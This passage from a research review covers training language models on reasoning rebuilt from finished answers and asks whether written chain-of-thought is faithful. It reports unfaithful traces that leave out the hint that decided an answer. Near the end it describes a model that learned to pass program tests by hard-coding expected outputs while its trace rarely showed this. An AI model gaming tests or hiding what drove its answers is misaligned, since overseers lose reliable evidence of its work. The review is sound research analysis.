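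The experts may have had information that the students lacked, because they could read each opinion in full, while the students saw at most 4,096 tokens of it during training. If the ruling was cut off, an expert's summary would have trained the student to state an outcome that wasn't in its input. However, Elaraby and colleagues report that longer training inputs brought only marginal gains, so the missing text is unlikely to be the main cause. They suspect that students learn more easily from a teacher whose writing resembles their own, which may be why the larger Qwen3 model taught them better than the lawyers did.

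## Can missing reasoning be rebuilt from the finished result?

Experts rarely record how they reached a result, but a language model can read the result and write a plausible account of the missing reasoning. Developers can then train another model on both. If this works, they get something like process data without asking the experts for anything more.

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, describe a text as a compressed record of its author's thinking. Someone who reads a research paper closely undoes part of the compression by working out why each claim follows. Ruan and colleagues suggest this may be one reason people learn from far less text than language models need.

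The compression loses information, though. An author could have reached "12 × 34 = 408" by adding 48 and 360, by adding 340 and 68, or by using a calculator. A model can generate reasoning that leads to the result, but the result alone isn't enough to establish whether the author reasoned that way. This may not matter for training, as long as the reasoning is sound and a student could have produced it without already knowing the result.

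### Inferring the thoughts behind a text

Let X be a passage of text and Z the thoughts behind it. Ruan and colleagues treat Z as a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes but that helps to explain what they do observe:

p(Z, X) = p(Z) × p(X | Z)

Ordinary training only makes the passage, X, more probable. Ruan and colleagues train a single model both to infer the thoughts, Z, from the passage, q(Z | X), and to produce the thoughts followed by the passage, p(Z, X). For each passage, they randomly place the thoughts either after it, which trains the first ability, or before it, which trains the second.

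GPT-4o-mini wrote the first set of thoughts. It read each passage, about eight sentences on average, with the text before it, and filled in missing background and steps. For example, one web page on a statistical method tells readers to centre their data on zero first. GPT-4o-mini added the explanation that the variances would otherwise reflect the average of the data.

The student model was TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and had no special training in mathematics. The available training data was 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages, and there was enough computing power to process 8 billion tokens.

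| Training text | MATH, competition problems (%) | GSM8K, school word problems (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same pages, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 8 billion tokens of different pages | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| Paraphrases of the pages | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| Paraphrases with reasoning added | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| The pages with inferred thoughts | 25.4 | 33.6 |

The student model trained with inferred thoughts did better than one trained on about 17 times as much human text. The reasoning accounts for only part of the improvement, since training on plain paraphrases also doubled the MATH score. Adding reasoning to the paraphrases raised it by another 8 points, and keeping the thoughts separate from the text raised it by 6 more.

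GPT-4o-mini is much stronger than TinyLlama, so TinyLlama may simply have learned mathematics from it. To reduce this concern, Ruan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini's thoughts only to get TinyLlama started. TinyLlama then wrote its own thoughts for a larger set of pages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of it on the results. They repeated this several times, and MATH scores rose for three rounds.

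In each round, the model wrote four candidate thoughts for a passage and chose one at random, with probability proportional to a weight:

w = p(Z) × p(X | Z) / q(Z | X)

The weight favours thoughts that the model might have had before seeing the passage and that make the passage likely. Suppose the passage is "408". After seeing it, the model proposes "split 34 into 4 and 30" with probability 0.2 and "it has to be 408" with probability 0.6. Without seeing it, the model would have had the first thought with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.001. If the first leads to 408 nine times out of ten and the second always does, their weights are 0.45 and about 0.002. The model will nearly always keep the first, even though it proposed the second more often.

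### Adding thoughts after the text

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-Training*, used a simpler method on a larger scale. A model read each document and simulated an expert thinking it through, and the training text consisted of the document followed by these thoughts. One document gives 890 as the answer to what appears to be a well-known problem: find the largest whole number n for which n + 10 divides n³ + 100. It is hard to get from the question to 890 in one step, but not with some algebra:

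n³ + 100 = (n + 10)(n² − 10n + 100) − 900

Since n + 10 must divide 900, the largest possible n is 890. The thoughts come after the document, so they can't help the student predict this 890, but they may help with similar problems later.

Wang and colleagues trained two models with 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, one on plain text and the other on text with added thoughts. The plain-text model was trained on about three times as many documents, because thoughts took up much of the other model's training text. Even so, the model trained with thoughts scored 50.1% on GSM8K and 21.8% on MATH, compared with 19.2% and 9.1% for the plain-text model. They estimate that adding thoughts cuts the training tokens needed for a given performance by a factor of three.

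Adding the thoughts probably saves much less computing power than it saves training tokens. Writing the thoughts took about 20,000 hours on A100 chips. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token, with chips running at 40% of their maximum speed), training on them would take roughly 11,000 hours. Reaching the plain model's level with a third of the tokens would therefore take about 10,000 hours for writing and training combined, nearly as much as training the plain model. Later models could reuse the thoughts and so need less computing power. The threefold saving in tokens also leaves out the text used to train Qwen3-8B, which wrote the thoughts.

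In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Kim, Kotha and colleagues compared reasoning with other kinds of rewriting. They trained small models on 200 million tokens of web text plus material written by Llama 3.1 8B, and tested how well the models predicted new web text. Adding paraphrases helped as much as having 1.48 times as much original text. Joining all the paraphrases of a page into one long document raised this to 1.64 times, and inserting reasoning between the parts of each page raised it to 1.80. So more than half of the benefit didn't require any reasoning.

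Kim and colleagues also point out that Ruan and colleagues found no improvement in predicting mathematical web pages. TinyLlama's higher test scores may therefore come more from practice in writing out solutions than from a better understanding of the pages.

### Explaining a known answer

An earlier method, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in *STaR* (2022), starts with questions and answers but no reasoning. *EpiCaR* (2026) summarises it in four steps:

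1. The model writes a reasoning trace and an answer for each question.
2. The developers keep the traces that led to the correct answer.
3. For the questions it got wrong, the model sees the correct answer as a hint and writes a trace that leads to it.
4. The developers train the model on both sets of traces, then repeat the process.

The third step produces rationalised traces. These end in the right answer, as do those from the second step, but Bayes' rule shows an important difference:

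P(trace | question, answer) ∝ P(trace | question) × P(answer | question, trace)

A trace fits the left-hand side only if the model might write it without knowing the answer and it leads to that answer. The second step guarantees both, because the model wrote those traces without the answer, whereas the third step guarantees only that the trace leads to the answer. Ruan and colleagues use weights to correct for this, but the weights rely on the model's own estimate of what it would have thought.

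The third step is useful because the second provides nothing for problems the model can't solve. *STaR* reports that GPT-2, an early language model, was too weak to get started even on arithmetic. Yes-or-no questions cause the opposite problem, because bad reasoning often reaches the right answer by luck and passes the filter.

*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) shows how strongly a supplied answer can steer a reasoning trace. The experimenters replaced the correct answer given to a teacher model with a randomly chosen wrong one. A teacher that normally received the answer reached the wrong answer four to five times as often as a teacher guided by a tuned prompt instead. In one case, the correct option was C but the experimenters supplied A, and the teacher argued that A was correct and that this ruled out the rest. Students gained only 0.3 points in mathematics from the teacher that normally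 received the answers, compared with 8.1 from the other teacher.

### Measuring dependence on the answer

The writer of a rationalised trace knows the answer, but the student will have to reason without it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) focus on this mismatch in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* and propose three measures of how far a trace depends on the answer.

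- Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the trace. Rarer words count for more, and words from the question don't count.
- Trajectory anchoring is how much more predictable each token of the trace becomes to a model that can see the answer.
- Probabilistic anchoring is how much more predictable the answer becomes to a model that has read the trace.

If Q is the question, A the answer and r₁, r₂, … the tokens of the trace, then

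trajectory anchoring = average over t of [H(rₜ | Q, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁) − H(rₜ | Q, A, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)]

where H is entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token. For instance, if a model without the answer finds eight tokens equally likely and a model with the answer finds only four equally likely, the difference is one bit.

A high score doesn't prove that a trace is bad, because a sound derivation of 408 also makes 408 easier to predict. The scores mean more when compared with those of traces written without the answer. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, those traces averaged 0.02 for trajectory anchoring, while ordinary rationalised traces averaged 0.32.

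### Telling the writer to hide the answer

An obvious remedy is to tell the writer not to reveal the answer. Peng and colleagues tried this with questions from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots. In one prompt, they repeatedly forbade the writer to give away anything from the answer. In a harsher version, they threatened it with punishment by "the Almighty Ruler". They also tried having the writer write an abstract outline first.

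| Instruction to the writer | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explain the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Explain it without revealing it | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with a threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

These scores are rescaled to a range of 0 to 100. For the trajectory and probabilistic measures, 0 is the average for traces written without the answer.

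Requiring the model not to reveal the answer slightly reduced its use of the answer's words but increased trajectory anchoring. Peng and colleagues compare this to a finding in psychology that people who try not to think of a white bear think of it more, because they have to keep checking for the thought. The model may likewise have to keep track of the answer as it writes to avoid revealing it.

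They have not tested this explanation by looking inside the model. A simpler explanation is that a trace that withholds its conclusion may be harder to follow for a model that doesn't have the answer. That would raise the first entropy in the formula and widen the gap, even if the writer relied on the answer no more than before.

The increase may also be small. With Qwen3-8B, trajectory anchoring rose only from 49.6 to 50.8. An earlier version of the study used a different measure, and the apparent increase on that measure did not hold up after recalibration. There is stronger evidence that hiding the answer fails to remove the dependence than that hiding it increases the dependence.

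The outline method instead gives the writer a list of steps to follow. Each step has a label, such as "plan", "infer", "evaluate" or "backtrack", and describes an operation but not its result. For 12 × 34, the steps might be to split one number into easy parts, multiply the other number by each part, add the products, and check the total against a nearby product. The writer then expands these steps into a full trace.

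The writer can see the answer at both stages, so the answer can still influence the trace despite the outline. On the original scale, trajectory anchoring fell from 0.32 to 0.23, which is still about ten times the level in traces written without the answer. A stricter test would have the writer expand the outline without seeing the answer, but Peng and colleagues did not report one.

### The fall on AIME

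Peng and colleagues then trained students on traces for 100,000 LMArena questions. They tested two of the students on AIME 2025, a 30-problem mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Training traces | Qwen3-8B, AIME | Qwen3-8B, GPQA | Qwen3-32B, AIME | Qwen3-32B, GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 70.0 | 58.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
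| Ordinary rationalised traces | 33.3 | 49.5 | 56.7 | 60.6 |
| Traces that hide the answer | 35.0 | 51.0 | 52.5 | 60.1 |
| Outline method, prompted writer | 40.0 | 53.2 | 56.7 | 62.7 |
| Outline method, specially trained writer | 44.2 | 56.6 | 59.2 | 65.2 |

Qwen3-8B's AIME score fell from 70.0% to 33.3% after training on ordinary rationalised traces. Peng and colleagues argue that the model learned from these traces a confident, direct style of reasoning that fails when the answer isn't known in advance. The loss of 11 problems out of 30 is too large to be explained by chance, but other features of the training could explain much of it.

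The LMArena questions contained little competition mathematics, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. Training on them four times could have weakened the students' mathematical ability no matter how the traces were written. The traces may also have been too short. Those in the anchoring analysis averaged around 350 tokens, and a reasoning model often needs thousands for an AIME problem. If the training traces were similarly short, Qwen3-8B may have learned to stop reasoning too early.

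Training another student on traces for the same questions, written without the answers, would help separate these explanations. Peng and colleagues made a similar comparison, but with a smaller training set and only on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests. Students scored 45.2 with forward traces, written without the answer, and 44.0 with ordinary rationalised traces, written with the answer in view. That gap could easily be chance, although a repeat with another teacher and judge gave a similar result (37.8 against 35.4). The outline method, which also uses the answer, scored 48.2 in the first comparison, so traces written with the answer in view can be at least as useful as forward traces on this kind of task.

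The outline method's advantage on AIME is also uncertain. The improvement from 33.3% to 44.2% amounts to about three problems, and part of it came from a specially trained writer. With prompting alone, the outline added two problems for Qwen3-8B and none for Qwen3-32B.

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) more directly compares a student trained on traces written with knowledge of the answer and one trained on traces written without it. When they later solved MATH-500 problems on their own, the first student was more likely to state its answer early and then justify it. A gap of 9.4 percentage points remained on the 387 problems that all the models got right, so the difference was not due to the first student solving easier problems. Students therefore pick up the habit of rationalising from their training traces,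 even if it accounts for only part of Qwen3-8B's fall.

### Which students benefit?

Rebuilt reasoning greatly improved some students and made others worse. One possible reason is how well they could already reason.

| Student | Test | Without rebuilt reasoning (%) | With it (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | MATH | 5.7 | 25.4 |
| 8B model trained from scratch | MATH | 9.1 | 21.8 |
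| Llama 3.2 3B | AIME 2024 | 5.8 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AIME 2024 | 50.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | AIME 2025 | 70.0 | 33.3 |

The Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 results come from another experiment by Wang and colleagues. They trained existing models on 100 billion tokens of documents with thoughts, then on traces from DeepSeek's R1. They suggest that Llama gained more because its original training data contained less reasoning material. However, they did not train the comparison models on the 100 billion tokens, so some of the gains may have come from the documents rather than the thoughts.

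A student model that can barely reason has little ability for training to damage, and even a trace written backwards from the answer can teach it how to set out a calculation. Qwen3-8B already had an effective way of searching for solutions, and imitating the new traces may have replaced it with a worse one. This resembles expertise reversal, in which teaching that helps novices hinders experts, though the limits of human working memory can't explain the effect in a language model.

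The pattern is only suggestive, because Qwen3-8B also trained on everyday questions while the other students trained largely on mathematical text. Giving the same rationalised traces to students of different abilities would be a better test.

The student may also learn more from traces that suit it. Wang and colleagues found that Llama scored 17.7% on AIME 2024 after training on traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but 11.7% after training on traces from a 7-billion-parameter model. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026), an unrelated project, trained Qwen3.5-9B on answers written by Anthropic's Fable 5 and rebuilt the traces in the style of the student's own model family. The student scored 68.3% on HumanEval+, a programming test, with the rebuilt traces and 64.6% with Fable 5's own. The gap is six problems, and each score comes from a single training run. The student trained on Fable 5's traces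 had also dropped to 33.5% at one point before recovering, so the final ranking could be luck.

How the traces were rebuilt made a much larger difference. With answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1-SOL, the same student scored 59.2% when the traces matched the style of the student's model family and 3.7% when they were rebuilt with the method of Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues had reported gains from rebuilt traces. Wang found that traces from their method often restated the answer instead of deriving it, and that the student increasingly fell into repetitive loops.

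In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), a teacher model repairs the student's own reasoning using the evidence supplied with the question. If the student's draft is wrong, the teacher also receives the correct answer, but must treat it as "a checking hint, not evidence" and must not invent facts to support it. This approach should keep the reasoning closer to something the student could have written. The teacher must also avoid mentioning that it had the answer, but similar instructions did little to reduce dependence on the answer in Peng and colleagues' experiment.

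### Recovering what experts can't explain

All these methods rebuild the reasoning behind one text or answer at a time. A model can also look for reasoning that many expert decisions have in common. This might recover tacit knowledge, skills people use but can't fully put into words.

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this with mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They gave GPT-4o 320 short conversations in which a pupil made a mistake, each with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. They asked it to describe, as a series of steps, how the experts decided what to say. They then compared its description with a three-step framework that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

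They first prompted GPT-4o with each set of guidance and had it reply to new mistakes. GPT-4o then rated the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, care and how human they sounded. Replies based on the guidance drawn from conversations scored 0.25 points higher on average than those based on the experts' framework. They also scored 0.28 points higher than replies based on guidance that GPT-4o had written without seeing any conversations, so the examples did help.

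People who had never tutored mathematics benefited too. Cho and colleagues gave each group of about 90 people different guidance and had them reply to pupils' mistakes. The guidance from conversations narrowed the gap between novices and experts by 0.52 points more than the experts' framework did.

Most of this advantage came from sounding more caring. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant in either experiment. The second step in GPT-4o's instructions was to acknowledge the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the novices' replies began with something like "Great job" or "Good try". The experts' framework also included encouragement, but only as one option in a long list. The novices may have done better because GPT-4o's instructions were easier to follow, not because they contained something the experts couldn't explain.

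Eight experienced tutors rated some of the replies, and their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's. But the replies that GPT-4o wrote with its own guidance scored 0.68 points higher than the experts' actual replies. If the guidance had only captured how the experts thought, the two sets of replies should have scored about the same. The scoring may partly reward explicit praise that the experts chose not to give.

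The model's ability also matters. When Cho and colleagues repeated the first experiment with Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model, its guidance worked no better than no guidance and worse than the experts' framework.

A comparison with general advice provides better evidence of mathematical tutoring knowledge. Cho and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's guidance with tips from two university websites on responding to students' mistakes in any subject. Overall scores did not differ significantly, but replies based on the tutoring conversations scored 0.40 and 0.60 points higher for usefulness.

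## Does training on written steps make the written reasoning faithful?

A model trained on written steps learns to write steps, but it doesn't have to use them to reach its answer, because training rewards the same answer equally if the model gets it directly from the problem. Whether the model uses the steps depends on which method it learns first and which predicts the answers better.

### Following a step or skipping it

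Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied this choice in small transformers that learned arithmetic from scratch. The arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers wrap around after 96 like hours on a clock, and −1 becomes 96. A typical training example is

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The researchers corrupted some of the examples. With probability ε₁ they replaced one of the two multiplied numbers in the prompt with a random number, and with probability ε₂ they replaced the first number in the middle step. They always kept the answer to the original problem.

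To test whether a model uses the middle step it writes, Wang and colleagues changed that step and looked at the answer. Suppose the model writes "18 − 19" and they change it to "50 − 19". A model that follows the step answers 31, which they call stepwise reasoning. A model that works from the prompt still answers 96, which they call skip-step reasoning. Their main measure is the non-flip rate, the share of answers that stay the same after a random change to the step. It is close to 0% for a model that always follows the step and 100% for one that always skips it.

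The noise determines whether following the written step or skipping it is more accurate. Ignoring lucky matches, following the step gives the right answer with probability 1 − ε₂, and skipping it with probability 1 − ε₁. With 1% noise in the prompt and 10% in the step, following gives 90% accuracy and skipping gives 99%. A model trained on such data first learned to follow the step, reaching about 90% accuracy, then later learned to skip it and reached about 99%. Its accuracy improved steadily even as it stopped using the written step to reach its answer. Extra training had the opposite effect on the networks whose answers were temporarily more accurate than their traces, but those networks trained on correct steps.

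Between the two stages, the model went through a mixed stage in which it spread its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers whenever the prompt and the step disagreed. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a primitive form of self-verification. The model had learned to detect the disagreement, but it would have guessed better by splitting its probability between the two candidate answers. With 10% noise in both places, one of those two is correct in about 95% of disagreements. Models trained with these noise levels never got past the mixed stage.

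At each level of prompt noise, the models followed their steps as long as step noise stayed below a threshold, above which the non-flip rate rose sharply. This threshold was higher than the prompt noise, so models still followed the step even when skipping it would have been slightly more accurate. The threshold's exact value isn't very informative, because models trained on different random samples switched at different times and sometimes ended up in different modes.

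With clean data, where every example is correct, both routes always give the right answer, so nothing in the training formula favours the faithful one. The models still followed the written step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules before complicated ones. The faithful route is simpler because getting 96 from "18 − 19" takes one operation, while getting it from "2 × 9 − 19" takes two.

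The researchers tested this explanation in two ways. First, they lengthened the prompts to three operations. Models then tolerated noisier steps before they began to skip them, though the researchers had also changed the modulus to 29. Second, they reversed the order of the two expressions, making "18 − 19" the prompt and "2 × 9 − 19" the written step. The models still took the answer from "18 − 19" and ignored the step they had just written. So clean steps led to faithful reasoning only when the step left an easier problem than the original. Steps in an expert's solution usually do simplify the problem, but training on remarks that justify a step without simplifying anything may not make the reasoning faithful.

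### Do shortcuts make the trace less faithful?

Wang and colleagues also report that models skip steps more often when the problem offers a shortcut. They used problems of the form (a − b) × c → d × c → answer, modulo 38, and counted a problem as having a shortcut if c was 0, 2 or 19, because the answer is then often 0.

The paper's first evidence that the models skipped their written steps more on shortcut problems is a lower non-flip rate. But by the paper's own definition, a lower rate means that the models followed their steps more. This may be a slip, since two other measures do point towards skipping. On shortcut problems, changing a step altered the model's answer probabilities less, and the model more often gave a right answer after writing a wrong step.

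However, a model that always followed its written step would produce that pattern too. If c is 0, then d × c is 0 for every d, so changing d can't change the answer and a wrong d can't make it wrong. If c is 19, the answer depends only on whether d is odd or even, so half of all random changes have no effect. Such a model would keep its answer after about 52% of changes on the shortcut problems and about 8% on the full set. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that shortcuts made these models less faithful. A hint in the prompt would be a fairer test, because it leaves the step as informative as before.

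### Traces from the wrong problem

A model that becomes more accurate after training on traces may not have learned to reason as the traces do. Several research groups have tested this by damaging the traces.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained networks from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each trace listed the cells that A*, a standard search algorithm, checked on its way to the goal. The first network trained on correct traces. The second trained on the same mazes and paths, but each trace came from a different maze. The third trained on the paths alone. On new mazes of the same kind, the first network solved 79.9%, the second 83.3% and the third 10.0%.

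The second network wrote a fluent search of another maze and then solved the one in the prompt. Its trace contained nothing about the maze it was solving, so it can't have been faithful. On a different type of maze, with randomly placed walls, training on swapped traces gave 89.1% accuracy, compared with 56.2% for training on correct ones.

Irrelevant text may help so much because writing gives a transformer more room to compute, which it could use to work on the real maze whatever the tokens mean. The model may also learn general facts from the traces, such as which cells are next to each other, that hold in every maze. Valmeekam and colleagues emphasise consistency. In a smaller experiment, they found that swapping only some of the traces gave worse results than swapping none or all of them. This makes sense if a network trained on a mixture can't learn whether to rely on the trace, much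 like the arithmetic models whose steps were sometimes wrong.

The network trained on correct traces may have scored lower because it relied on the traces it wrote. An A* trace can run to thousands of tokens, and a network that relies on it can go wrong after a single error. When this network found a correct path, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time, as one would expect if the path usually came from the trace.

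Training on irrelevant traces worked much worse in another experiment. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained GPT-2-sized networks on computer-generated school word problems, such as finding how many organs the animals in a salt marsh have in total. Training problems needed up to 15 operations, and some test problems needed more. Besides swapping traces, they scrambled the words and numbers in the first part of each one.

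| Training traces | All problems up to 15 operations (%) | 15 operations (%) | 20 operations (%) | 23 operations (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

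A network that always answers 0 would get about 15%. The 81.7% for swapped traces comes mostly from short problems, which the network could solve without using the trace. On long problems, the network with swapped traces did barely better than always answering 0, and at every level it did no better than a network that wrote no trace. In this experiment, the content of the trace mattered once problems were too long to solve without one.

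Light scrambling did not lower accuracy, even though the checking program rejected every trace the network wrote. However, the scrambled part still contained the right names and numbers, and the other sentences still showed the working. As the researchers scrambled more of the trace, accuracy on longer problems fell. With three-quarters of the sentences scrambled, it was worse than with no trace.

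### Traces that end in the wrong answer

Reasoning that reaches a wrong answer is a milder kind of damage, and pretrained models lose little accuracy when trained on it. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each. They trained one copy of each student model on the 22,222 attempts with right answers and another on the 25,778 with wrong answers. On mathematics tests, the copies trained on wrong answers were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on right answers.

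Yu and colleagues conclude that student models mainly learn ways of reasoning, such as how to divide up a problem and keep a long derivation going, and apply them to knowledge they already have. Their best evidence is that the base version of Qwen3-4B solved 13.1% of the training problems before training and 34.6% after training on wrong attempts at them, so it wasn't memorising the answers.

Three things limit what the comparison shows. A long solution with one arithmetic error can still contain twenty sound steps for a student model to learn from. Wrong attempts also come more often from hard problems, which may make them more instructive in other ways. Finally, the student models had already trained on a lot of mathematics, unlike the networks that learned word problems from scratch.

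Other experiments with pretrained models also found that correct traces aren't always the best training data. *Position* (2025), which argues against describing traces as thinking, reports that models trained on incorrect traces with correct answers did better at question answering than models trained on correct traces. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that traces written by a model, even those with wrong final answers, could be better training data than correct traces written by people. This is another sign that student models learn more easily from text similar to what they would write.

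So traces can teach a student at least two things. One is a general way of working, which the student can learn even from traces with many errors. The other is the calculation that a particular problem requires, which is essential for long problems. We can't tell from an improvement in accuracy which of them the student learned.

Training only on correct traces doesn't guarantee valid reasoning either. Puduppully and colleagues checked the traces of the network that had seen only valid ones. Its correct answers followed an invalid trace 0.5% of the time on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% of the time (750 of 2,376) on problems with 23. About half of these invalid traces had no formal or arithmetical errors but didn't match the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity.

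An invalid trace can still be faithful. If there are 21 manatees and 21 salivary glands, a network that adds the wrong count gets the right total by following an invalid step. Puduppully and colleagues measured validity and say they didn't measure whether the trace determined the answer.

### What fine-tuning does to a pretrained model

In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) tested whether training a pretrained model on a new task makes its written reasoning less faithful. They trained Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical, common-sense and mathematical questions. Only the mathematical examples included steps. After training, they asked the models to write out their reasoning, then they cut it short, paraphrased it, or replaced the later steps with dots.

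On average, the trained models' answers depended less on their traces, and the effect was larger for the smaller models when the training task needed little reasoning. Accuracy with written reasoning often fell too. This fits the idea that answer-only data teaches a model to go straight to the answer. But a model that has improved at medical questions may settle on the right answer earlier because it no longer needs the later steps. The tests count that as a loss of faithfulness, even if the trace accurately describes how the model could have reached its answer.

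Training on reasoning traces doesn't by itself make a model's written reasoning faithful. Jia and colleagues gave science questions with hints to a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. When a hint changed its answer, the model acknowledged the hint 54.3% of the time, while Qwen3-8B did so 89.4% of the time. Without the same measurement from before the training, we can't tell whether R1's traces made the model more or less likely to acknowledge hints. But the result does show that a model can learn to write long, detailed reasoning and still omit the hint that changed its answer in nearly half of these cases.

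### Choosing faithful examples

The simplest way to train for faithfulness is to train on reasoning that is already faithful. Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a model answer training questions with written reasoning and scored each trace with Lanham and colleagues' truncation test. A trace scored higher if the model became confident in its final answer later in the reasoning. They then trained the model on the highest-scoring traces.

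On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, GPT-3.5's faithfulness score rose from 0.40 to 0.51, while its accuracy fell from 47% to 43%, a drop that could be chance. Training on all the traces raised the score to 0.49, so most of the gain didn't come from selection. On algebra problems, selection didn't raise the score at all. The researchers also used the same test to choose the examples and to measure the result, which should have made improvement easier to find. With Llama 3 8B on a test of common misconceptions, they raised faithfulness, but accuracy fell by about 20%.

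### Training on altered steps

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, create examples in which a step matters, instead of searching for them. The model first writes a trace. The method then replaces one step with an irrelevant fact from a similar subject, so that "12 × 4 = 48" might become "105 + 106 = 211", and the model continues from there. The score for that step is

s = log p(answer | question, original trace) − log p(answer | question, altered trace)

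where "answer" is the model's original answer. A score of 1.71 means that the altered trace makes that answer about 5.5 times less likely. The method keeps altered traces with scores between 0.5 and 8, and trains the model on the text after the altered step, with more weight on higher scores. It also adds the correct answer to the end of many of the traces, to protect accuracy.

The table compares LIFT with training the same models on answers alone. The truncation score measures how much less likely the answer becomes when the later steps are missing.

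| Model and test | Faithfulness, answers only | Faithfulness, LIFT | Truncation, answers only | Truncation, LIFT | Accuracy, answers only (%) | Accuracy, LIFT (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 1.16 | 1.71 | 3.95 | 5.32 | 50 | 41 |
| Qwen3 8B, GSM8K | 0.58 | 1.33 | 3.47 | 4.66 | 90 | 87 |
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 0.59 | 1.12 | 2.54 | 3.87 | 90 | 90 |
| Mistral 7B, StrategyQA | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 77 | 84 |
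| Qwen3 8B, StrategyQA | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 87 | 91 |
| Qwen3 4B, StrategyQA | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 87 | 86 |

LIFT selects for the faithfulness score, so a rise in that score is expected. The truncation score is better evidence because LIFT doesn't train for it directly, and it rose in every case. But both gains may be partly due to the baseline, which was trained on answers alone. If such training makes traces less faithful, as Lobo and colleagues found, the gains over a model with no further training would be smaller.

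Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics fell by nine points, which is more than their own margins of error. Accuracy falls further without the added answers. When the researchers gave those answers no weight, Qwen3 8B's faithfulness score on GSM8K rose to 3.14 and its accuracy fell to 39%.

The conflict may be built into the training examples. A reasoning trace that goes wrong but ends in the correct answer resembles the corrupted examples in the modular arithmetic experiment, which had a wrong step before the right answer. Training on such examples rewards a model for giving answers that don't follow from its written steps.

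A higher score may not always be better. One test question was whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, an energetic kind of dance music, at a funeral. Before LIFT, changing any step of Qwen3 4B's reasoning had no effect on its answer. After LIFT, an irrelevant fact made the right answer about 20 times less likely. The model now depends on its steps, but few people would need steps to answer this question, and a careful reasoner would disregard the irrelevant fact.

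### Making the answer pass through the trace

Jia and colleagues try to weaken the direct route from the problem to the answer. They do this during reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own solutions and receives a reward for right answers. The rewards stay the same, but the way the model learns from them changes. They tested four methods:

- The update mask hides the problem from the answer tokens while the model's parameters change.
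- The gradient mask leaves the problem visible but stops training from strengthening the direct connection to it.
- CoT Gradient lets only the positions in the trace contribute directly to changes in the parameters.
- FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the problem in the most harmful direction it can find, so that the problem becomes a less reliable source for the answer.

They first trained Gemma 3 1B on arithmetic with a professor's guess in the prompt, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to copy the guess and seldom mentioned it. With all four methods, the guessed number appeared in the trace much more often. This is weak evidence that the trace is faithful, because a real calculation contains the number whenever the guess is right, and a calculation made up to justify the guess contains it even when the guess is wrong. A better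 test was to change the number in either the prompt or the trace and see which change affected the answer more. After ordinary training, the prompt had more influence than the trace. With three of the four methods, the trace had about as much influence as the prompt, or more.

Most of the methods reached about the same overall accuracy as ordinary training, roughly the 75% that a model can get by copying the guess. CoT Gradient also solved more of the problems where the guess was wrong.

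In a second task, Gemma 3 4B repaired faulty programs and received a reward for passing tests it could see. It learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. The trace rarely showed this with ordinary training or the gradient mask, but showed it much more often with the other three methods. Those methods didn't stop the cheating, and the programs passed only about 32% of the hidden tests with every method.

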